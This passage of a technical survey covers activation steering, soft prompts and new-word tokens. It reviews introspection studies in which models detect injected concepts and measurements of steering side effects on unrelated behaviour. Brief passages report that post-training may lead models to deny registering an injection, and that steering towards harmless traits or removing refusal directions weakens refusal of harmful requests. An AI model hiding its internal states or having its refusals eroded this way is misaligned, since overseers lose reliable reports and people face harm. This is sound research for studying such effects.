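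The soft prompt in front of the message closed 76 percent of the divergence, and the one trained inside commands closed 66 percent. The second reproduced the behaviour less well, but the model described it more clearly. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and a brooding, self-aware narrator, but also "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. An earlier summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), also lists the style of William S. Burroughs and says that no single description captures the whole behaviour.

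The post judges the descriptions by how well they seem to fit. Plug-in evaluation would be especially useful here. If "Emulate J.G. Ballard." removed most of the divergence and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" did not, the first would be the better description.

In this case the counts are complete enough to compute the exact overlap. The steering vector activated 3,579 features. The soft prompt in front of the message activated 21, all of them shared, so J = 21 / 3,579 = 0.006. The one trained inside commands activated 92 and shared 73, so

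J = 73 / (3,579 + 92 − 73) = 73 / 3,598 = 0.020.

Both numbers are tiny because the sets differ so much in size. Even if all 92 features had been shared, J would have been only 0.026. The shared features make up 100 percent of the features for the soft prompt in front of the message and 79 percent for the one inside commands, which reverses their order. But the 21 shared features in the first case were all anomaly and noise detectors, so the 100 percent isn't very informative either. Neither soft prompt activated the steering vector's strongest features, which respond to words for tone such as "hypnotic" and "decadent".

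The post calls this evidence preliminary. All of it comes from one small model, a few targets and a handful of descriptions for each. Repeating the training from different random starts would show how stable the descriptions and feature counts are.

### Codenames for cities and functions

One might expect two vectors that stand for the same concept to point in similar directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with codenames. In the city task, "City 12345" might stand for London. The training examples give the distance and compass direction from City 12345 to other cities but never its real name. The model then has to name the city and answer questions about it. In another task, six random letters stand for a Python function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2. The model trains on the function's outputs for various inputs and then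 has to describe the function in English and in code.

The researchers used gradient descent to train a steering vector for Gemma 3 12B and injected it only at the codename. This was enough for the model to answer many of the test questions about functions and some of those about cities. The vector thus linked a meaningless name to a concept the model already had, and the model could use the link for questions unlike those in training.

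An obvious way to build such a vector by hand is to average the model's activations over many uses of "London" and subtract its activation for "City 12345". Adding the difference to the codename's activation should turn it into the average for "London", and in early layers this vector also did well on the test.

In the comparisons shown, which use functions instead of cities, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the ones built by hand. A trained vector was no closer to the hand-built vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Training again from a different random start produced a vector that wasn't much like the first. Evidently, more than one direction can make the codename stand for its function.

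Different vectors can have the same effect because later layers respond only to some aspects of a vector. Suppose v₁ = (1, 5, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0, 5), and later layers use only the first coordinate. The cosine similarity between v₁ and v₂ is 1/26, about 0.04, but they have the same effect. In a real model, two vectors might also activate different detectors that lead to the same answer. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that a vector has failed to capture the concept.

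A high similarity is better evidence, because two nearly parallel vectors will usually have similar effects at the same layer and strength. But two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still differ substantially, since one has a component of length 0.44 at right angles to the other. The shared part may also have nothing to do with the concept. Opiełka and colleagues, for example, found very similar vectors for different word relations in the same question format. A similarity score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores for unrelated concepts whose vectors were extracted in the same way.

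Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that training produces a vector that steers the model towards its existing representation of the concept. If so, different vectors added at the codename should lead to similar activations a few layers later. Comparing those activations would be a more useful test than comparing the vectors.

Another way to read a direction is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to it and lists the words whose scores it raises most. For a vector related to cautious choices, extracted from a fine-tuned model, the list included "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet". For a Tokyo vector, it contained word fragments such as "teger" and "arrer". A direction that works in the middle of the network need not resemble any output word, so an unreadable list is weak evidence about what the direction means.

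### Does a model notice an injected concept?

In the tests so far, the model has to explain a vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) first tests whether the model notices one at all. He tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injected vector is a difference in activations, such as that between a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Anthropic, which developed the Claude models in the study, had announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

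Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models almost never reported an injection when there was none. In Lindsey's main example, Claude reported an injected thought before it had written anything about loudness or shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. Lindsey adds that only the detection and the name can be verified. Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense" may be embellishment.

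*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for the model to detect an injection from its own output. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector before asking whether a concept had been injected. The model could detect the injection only from traces in the stored attention data for the earlier tokens. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

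In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models on 500 concepts to detect injections, then tested them on 121 other concepts. The table compares results for several models. The Qwen2.5-Coder figures are probabilities of "yes", and the others are percentages of trials.

| Model | Noticed the injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | about 0% |
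| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, before training | 7.9% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, after training | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |

The results for Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts. The false-alarm rates are based on few trials. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

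The models' reports also depend on the prompt. In the Qwen2.5-Coder study, asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than accurately explaining the injection. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the accurate explanation, so the model evidently couldn't distinguish injection from fine-tuning. The helpful document instead lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

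A model that answers "no" may still have registered the injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen's intermediate layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Post-training may teach models to deny experiences like noticing an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the directions associated with refusal from one Gemma model. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

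### Noticing without understanding

A model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama, at 21.3 percent. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses would likely be related to it, such as "river" for an injected "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation and conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual.

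A model can name an injected concept correctly without introspection, because steering towards a concept makes the model more likely to mention it anyway. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, it named the right concept much less often. In another test, they wrote the concept's name into the model's earlier turn. At layer 35 of Qwen, this raised correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, as one would expect if the injected vector needed time to influence the text.

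Even detection isn't entirely specific. With injection at one layer and a high strength, 29 percent of Qwen's responses included a claim that it felt as though it had hands. Reports of injected thoughts were more frequent than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. The answer was a number and the vector was gone by then, so a simple tendency to say the concept's name couldn't help the model answer correctly. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, predictions from the intermediate layers were correct 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death". Over all nine concepts, the predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 =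 3.17. So the model still had information about the concept's meaning and could match it to a word in a list.

But the same test never identified cats or bread, although the researchers had checked that injecting the cat vector during an answer made the model talk about cats. The test also identified concepts best in a condition where the model detected injections no better than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their result may show only that the injected representation persists, without the model recognizing it as injected. That would be less than introspection, but persistence matters more than recognition to someone who wants to add a concept.

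Training improves naming a great deal, and a score of 71.2 percent on 121 unfamiliar test concepts can't be luck. However, what the models learned depended closely on how Rivera and Africa had built their vectors. When they made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and rescaled them to the same length, a trained Gemma model detected at least 64 percent of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the original kind, but at most 9 percent of those below 0.3. A model's failure to notice a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks content. Noticing vectors also didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, the untrained Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 14.1 percent of the time and the trained one 39.6 percent.

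Lindsey's experiment with bread comes closer to testing whether a model uses an injected concept. He wrote the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Normally, Claude said that the word was an accident. When he had injected a vector for bread into the activations before the word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The vector changed Claude's judgement about an earlier word, which requires the model to connect the vector with that word. But the experiment only tests whether Claude can match a vector to its own name, not whether it can draw any conclusion about bread from the vector.

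All these detection experiments used concepts that the models already represented, since the vectors came from the models' own activations. If Lederman and Mahowald are right that detection doesn't depend on content, a model might also detect a vector for a concept it doesn't represent. It could then correctly report that something was unusual without having acquired any part of the concept.

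## Side effects on unrelated behaviour

Even a vector that represents the right concept can be a poor way to add it, because it may also change the model in other ways. The text can become repetitive or incoherent, or the model can lose a capability, such as arithmetic. The text can also stay fluent and correct while some other behaviour shifts, as when a model steered towards brevity also stops giving examples.

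Each of these harms needs its own measurement. For degraded text, researchers mostly use perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token)).

A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Researchers compute perplexity either on the steered model's own output, where broken sentences raise it, or on ordinary text that the steered model is made to predict. They measure lost capability with benchmarks that have an answer key, such as MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many academic subjects. Behaviours like empathy or caution have no answer key, so researchers use an LLM judge to score them.

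### Text quality and capability

In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) measured text quality and MMLU scores while making Gemma-2-2B write about seven ordinary things, including balloons, churches and clouds. Their methods rescale and shift each coordinate of the activations instead of adding one vector, so their exact figures don't apply to injection. One method, Act, computes the changes for each layer separately, while LinEAS trains the changes for all layers together. IF-Act is a version of Act that gives more weight to the examples that best express the concept.

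| Method | Output about the concept | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 6.6 | 32 | 54.9% |
| LinEAS | 54% | 8.4 | 55 | 49.9% |
| Act | 71% | 11.2 | 91 | 46.6% |
| IF-Act | 72% | 32.3 | 1,010 | 26.7% |

IF-Act has the highest concept score by one percentage point, but it leaves the model barely better than guessing on MMLU. On Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 28.9 percent, and the model mentioned the concept slightly less often than before.

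Some of the rise in perplexity comes from the intended change rather than from damage to the model. The experimenters wanted the model to assign more probability to balloons in every context, which makes it worse at predicting encyclopedia text. The drop on MMLU is harder to explain this way.

Suppressing a behaviour did much less damage than adding a concept. A weighted version of LinEAS cut the share of toxic continuations from Llama from 26.8 to 5.2 percent, while MMLU fell from 56.2 to 55.4 percent. Dixon and colleagues say this version largely preserves model quality, which is fair for toxicity but not for adding concepts, where it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 55.7 to 41.0 percent. Low damage in experiments that remove a concept is therefore not good evidence that adding one is safe.

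### Early evaluations of SAE features

In October 2024, Anthropic published a systematic test of side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 SAE features related to social bias and tested every steered model on two capability evaluations and two bias evaluations covering 11 types of bias. They found a "sweet spot", a range of strengths in which steering worked without much loss of capability, but stronger steering reduced capability. The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists sample answers at different strengths, such as completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" under a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". According to a summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, some features had effects outside their labelled subject, while a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of bias without harming the text.

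*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar side effects. Strengthening features for refusal made the model refuse harmless requests more often and also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

A single summary score can hide side effects on unrelated behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering away from stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate measures didn't reveal this difference.

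In these early studies, researchers looked for side effects in a few behaviours they had picked. Finding none there is only weak evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour was unaffected.

### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their list ranged from debugging habits to empathy, humour and refusal, and they kept every behaviour on it whatever the results.

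Each steering vector was a difference of means, computed from about 50 pairs of prompts that express or suppress its target behaviour, and was injected at every token in one middle layer. A vector counted as working only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector stayed in the study because other vectors could still affect them.

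Detecting a side effect requires a prompt that calls for the affected behaviour. For example, asking a model for a poem won't show whether it debugs code differently. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts from six settings: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and borderline requests that a model might refuse.

For each vector, they chose five evenly spaced strengths, limiting the range so that the perplexity of the text never rose by more than 20 percent. The side effects they found are therefore mostly changes in fluent text that a check on text quality would have missed. They generated four responses per prompt at each strength, or 20 per vector, for a total of about 128,000 per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

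The next step turns these scores into one number for each pair of behaviours. For one prompt, the researchers fit a straight line through the scores of behaviour j as the strength α of vector i increases. Its slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where s is the judge's score for a response and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for giving examples are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.3. Then the slope is 0.013 / 0.001 = 13 points per unit of strength. The whole range is only 0.04 wide, so the total change is 13 × 0.04 = 0.52 points. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the entry in row i and column j of what the researchers call the cross-effect matrix.

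Using five strengths instead of one allows a slope to be fitted to all 20 responses, so a single odd answer matters less. It also makes it possible to check whether the effect grows with strength, as a real effect should. The relationship was nearly linear.

### Which entries are real

An entry could differ from zero by chance, so Ong and colleagues run an ordinary t-test on each one. They divide the average slope by its standard error, which they estimate from how much the slopes differ between prompts.

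The trouble is the number of tests. Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 entries apart from each vector's effect on its own behaviour. At the usual 5 percent level, about 170 of them would look significant even if no vector had any side effect. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank for which

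p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 3,432.

For Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, which put the p-value cutoff at about 0.016. On average, at most 5 percent of them, or about 56, should be false alarms.

By this standard, vectors significantly affected 33 percent of the other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 49 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 percent in Qwen. That makes 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, but the strongest were over one point. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its tendency to offer unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points.

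A control with random directions, at 7.5 times the strength of the real vectors, changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points. This suggests that the side effects come from what the vectors represent, not from the disturbance itself. But the control covered just six entries, compared with thousands in the matrix, and used one random seed. It also isn't the most demanding comparison, because a random direction may point mostly where the model's activations hardly vary. A vector made from two arbitrary groups of ordinary prompts would resemble the real ones more closely.

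The scores come from an LLM judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the researchers' target of 0.70 for only four. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering causes changes an LLM judge can consistently detect, but weaker evidence that each change is labelled correctly.

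### One pattern behind most of the effects

Most of the side effects follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors make the model elaborate more and others make it terser, and many behaviours rise or fall with elaboration. If a_i is how much vector i makes the model elaborate and b_j is how much behaviour j depends on elaboration, the pattern predicts that

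effect of i on j ≈ a_i × b_j.

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. Both effects could occur even if neither vector encodes anything specific about examples.

Differences in response length account for at most 19 percent of the measured effects. The judge also does not seem to simply rate long answers higher on every scale, since the largest pattern explains only 9 to 10 percent of the variance on unsteered responses, which also vary in length.

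If a vector for a new concept makes answers longer, a group of other scores will probably change too, and some of those changes may look like signs of the concept. A vector that only makes the model elaborate would be a useful control. It wouldn't account for every effect, since roughly half of the significant effects stay largely the same when the researchers remove the main pattern of score changes.

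### Why similar directions can have different effects

Experimenters often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. They reason that if the vectors for brevity and politeness are nearly orthogonal, steering towards brevity should not affect politeness.

Checking cosine similarity cannot correctly predict all the side effects in the matrix, because it gives a pair of vectors the same score in either order. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Cosine similarity, like any other symmetric measure, gives the same prediction for both effects, so one prediction must be wrong. Among the pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18 to 26 percent have effects with opposite signs, depending on the model.

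A toy example shows how this can come about. Inducing a behaviour and recognizing it may involve different directions. Suppose that v is the direction an experimenter injects and r is the direction along which later layers detect the behaviour:

| Behaviour | v (induces it) | r (detects it) |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (−0.2, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

Injecting the vector for thoroughness raises the reading for uncertainty by (1, 0)·(0.3, 1) = 0.3. Injecting the vector for uncertainty lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.2, since (−0.2, 1)·(1, 0) = −0.2. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is about −0.2 in either order, so anyone relying on it would wrongly expect steering towards thoroughness to suppress uncertainty.

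Cosine similarity between steering vectors only weakly predicted their side effects, explaining at most 19 percent of the variance in held-out side effects across the three models. The best adjusted version reached 23 percent, but the best version differed between models, so choosing one would require the measured matrix. Opposite signs can't be the whole explanation, since most pairs that affect each other do so in the same direction.

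### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues turned the distinction between inducing and detecting into a forecasting method. It needs only ordinary, unsteered responses, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, and has three steps:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear readout r_j that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a layer a little above the injection.
2. Train a matrix W that predicts the activations at that higher layer from those at the injection layer.
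3. For a new steering vector v_i, compute the forecast Wv_i · r_j. A positive number means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative one means that it should weaken it.

The matrix W represents the four or five layers between injection and readout. Because v_i and r_j have different roles, the predicted effect of thoroughness on uncertainty can differ from that of uncertainty on thoroughness. The method also works for behaviours that nobody has steered successfully, since it only requires detecting them.

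In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got the sign right in 66 to 75 percent of the cases where it predicted the largest effects, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. This comparison appears in an appendix, while the paper describes the method's result as a substantial improvement over simple baselines. The method has a clearer advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects from most positive to most negative, but its correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.27 to 0.39.

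The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only 18 to 23 percent of the largest effects. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering identified the large effects better, but that requires having already steered the model many times. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

W may also be wrong for new concepts. The researchers fitted it to activations that the model produces on its own, and they took every steering vector from the model too. A trained vector can push activations far outside the range W was fitted to, as the poor SAE reconstruction of one soft prompt suggested.

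### Harmless concepts and refusal

Steering a model towards a harmless trait, such as a particular output style or compliance with benign requests, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues cite several recent evaluations that found this, including work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025), Siu and colleagues (2025) and Xiong and colleagues (2026).

Checking the vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction doesn't help either. In the three-model study, this similarity had no positive correlation with the measured change in refusal, so a low value is no evidence that refusal will stay intact.

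Goyal and Daumé, of the University of Maryland, propose organizing the tests around three questions: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those related behaviours survive a change in the kind of input. Their example is steering that aims to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. The related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, which the model should still do whether those requests are plain or unusual. The 96 prompts in the cross-effect study don't cover the third question, because they include borderline requests but no deliberate attempts to get around a refusal.

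### What a new word guarantees

A neologism avoids many of these problems when nobody uses it. Hewitt and colleagues stress that the model's output is guaranteed to stay the same if the new word isn't in the prompt. No experiment is needed to confirm this, because training changes only the new word's vector, which the model uses only when the word is present.

Adding a word to the vocabulary can affect unrelated behaviour if it also lets the model produce that word. If the new word then got a probability of 1 percent at some point, the probabilities of all other tokens would shrink by 1 percent. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this in their later experiments by blocking the word from the output. Researchers who also train an output vector, so that the model can write the word itself, no longer have an exact guarantee that unrelated behaviour stays the same unless they block the word in the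 same way.

Fine-tuning affects every request, and so do soft prompts and injections if they are applied to every input. A neologism can't affect a request unless it is in the prompt, and the same is true of an ordinary English instruction. This is therefore a reason to choose neologisms over fine-tuning, but not over prompting.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens when the word is present. With the hallucination token, for instance, the model gave many fewer correct answers. The word can also affect answers for longer than a user might expect, because every later token in the conversation can attend to it. A request for a ~short answer in the first message could still affect an answer about medication in the fifth. If a developer puts the word in a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, the guarantee never applies.

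None of the neologism experiments described earlier measured anywhere near 67 behaviours with the new word in the prompt. The closest is the check on Mistral, in which a judge rated the accuracy and relevance of the answers. An easy way to test more broadly would be to append "Give me a ~c answer." to every question in a benchmark and compare the results with those for an equivalent English sentence.

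### Injecting everywhere or only in the prompt

An experimenter can limit the damage by injecting the vector at fewer tokens. The usual method adds it at every token, including each one the model writes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with adding it only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Nothing is then added while the model writes its answer, so the vector affects the new tokens only through their attention to the altered ones. In this way, prompt-only injection resembles a soft prompt that acts partway up the network.

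They used gradient descent to learn each vector's direction and strength on concepts from AxBench. They tested the models on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and averaged the results over 50 concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B. The last two columns show AxBench's overall score, from 0 to 2, for how well the models worked the concept into their answers to the arithmetic problems.

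| Condition | Arithmetic, 2B | Arithmetic, 32B | MMLU, 2B | MMLU, 32B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 97.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Text prompt | 61.0 | 93.4 | 53.7 | 63.8 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Always-on injection | 10.7 | 6.6 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Prompt-only injection | 50.5 | 78.2 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 0.36 | 1.04 |

Always-on injection made the models lose nearly all their ability to do arithmetic. Yet on AxBench's usual open-ended instructions, the same kind of vector scored 0.736 with the 2B model, slightly above the text prompt's 0.698. A judge can rate an answer as fluent and relevant without checking any reasoning, so a researcher who tested only on AxBench might have preferred the vector.

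Prompt-only injection did far less damage. With the 2B model, this is partly because it affected the output less, as the lower steering score shows. A weaker effect can't explain the result for the 32B model, where prompt-only injection both steered better and preserved more arithmetic ability. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the model being able to carry the concept forward by itself from a few altered tokens.

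With the 32B model, adding the vector at every prompt token instead of four raised the concept score from 1.33 to 1.58, but lowered the overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, from 1.16 to 0.88. Bao and colleagues found that always-on and prompt-only injection have different best directions, so a vector trained for one method doesn't work well for the other.

Reducing the injection strength doesn't solve the problem. The researchers ran always-on injection at 80 and 50 percent of its trained strength and tested it with requests to avoid the concept. Weaker injection preserved more accuracy but was easier for these requests to override. Prompt-only injection achieved a better balance, and the full-strength always-on vectors were the hardest to override.

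The paper counts resistance to such requests as a strength. That makes sense if the aim is to enforce a behaviour, but resistance is arguably a fault if the aim is to add a concept. A model that understands weddings can also leave them out when a user asks, just as a model that has learned a new word should be able to give an answer that is *not* ~c.

### Injecting only when a condition holds

Another option is to inject the vector only for some inputs:

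h′ = h + α g(x) v,

where g(x) is 1 if the input x calls for the concept and 0 otherwise. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods of this kind for steering refusal. CAST looks at patterns in the activations to decide whether to steer. SafeSwitch uses a trained detector for the same purpose. AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the input instead of choosing between on and off.

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector v with one that depends on the activation h. In simplified form, it adds αMh instead of αv and learns the matrix M under the constraint that Mh is close to zero for harmless inputs. Activations from those inputs therefore stay almost unchanged.

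Conditional injection makes side effects less frequent but no less severe. If the detector wrongly switches on for 2 percent of unrelated requests, those requests get the full-strength injection. The detector also needs a signal that the concept is relevant. Models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so detecting harmful requests is feasible. If the model does not represent a concept, the model's activations may contain no such signal, and the experimenter would have to supply one, for instance by searching the request for the words "Austral Tower". With a neologism, the user chooses when to invoke the concept by writing the word.

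### What a side-effect test should include

The easiest control to run is a random vector of the same length, injected at the same layer and tokens. If it does as much damage as the concept vector, the damage comes from disturbing the activations, not from the concept. Several random vectors are needed, since some may do more damage than others. Vectors for unrelated concepts are a useful second control because they resemble the concept vector more closely than random ones do. For a new word, the equivalent controls are a random input vector and the trained vector of another word.

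Testing several strengths matters because a method can look safe or destructive depending on the strength used. It also allows a fairer comparison between methods. IF-Act looked marginally better than Act on concept score alone, but the order might well be reversed at equal MMLU scores. Dixon and colleagues suggest that future work compare methods at matched capability or perplexity.

The experimenter should choose a long list of behaviours to test before seeing any results. A developer who adds a concept for concise answers will check whether the answers are still correct, but may not think to check whether the model still asks for clarification or refuses as before. The prompts must also give each behaviour a chance to appear. If the test finds no effect, the report should include the smallest effect the test could have detected. In the cross-effect study, that was about 0.10 to 0.12 points.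 A benchmark of 100 questions is much less sensitive, since a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Finally, the same model should be given the concept as plain text for comparison. *Mind the Coherence Gap* made a comparison like this for Auto Steer, Goodfire's automatic feature-steering tool, and found that the steered models had trouble producing coherent text. A text baseline also helps separate the side effects of the method from those of the concept. When Gemma-2-2B had to work a concept into its arithmetic answers, a text prompt lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points. Prompt-only injection lowered it by 28.5 points, so using the vector added roughly 10 points to the loss, even though the answers expressed the concept less well.

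The cross-effect study has no such text baseline. Its vector for clear policy explanations made Gemma give more unrequested suggestions, but a written request for clear explanations might do the same. If so, the change would come from the concept as Gemma understands it, rather than from the use of a vector. For an invented concept like the Austral Tower, the text baseline would be the full article in the prompt, and any damage the vector does beyond the article's would come from compressing the concept into a vector.
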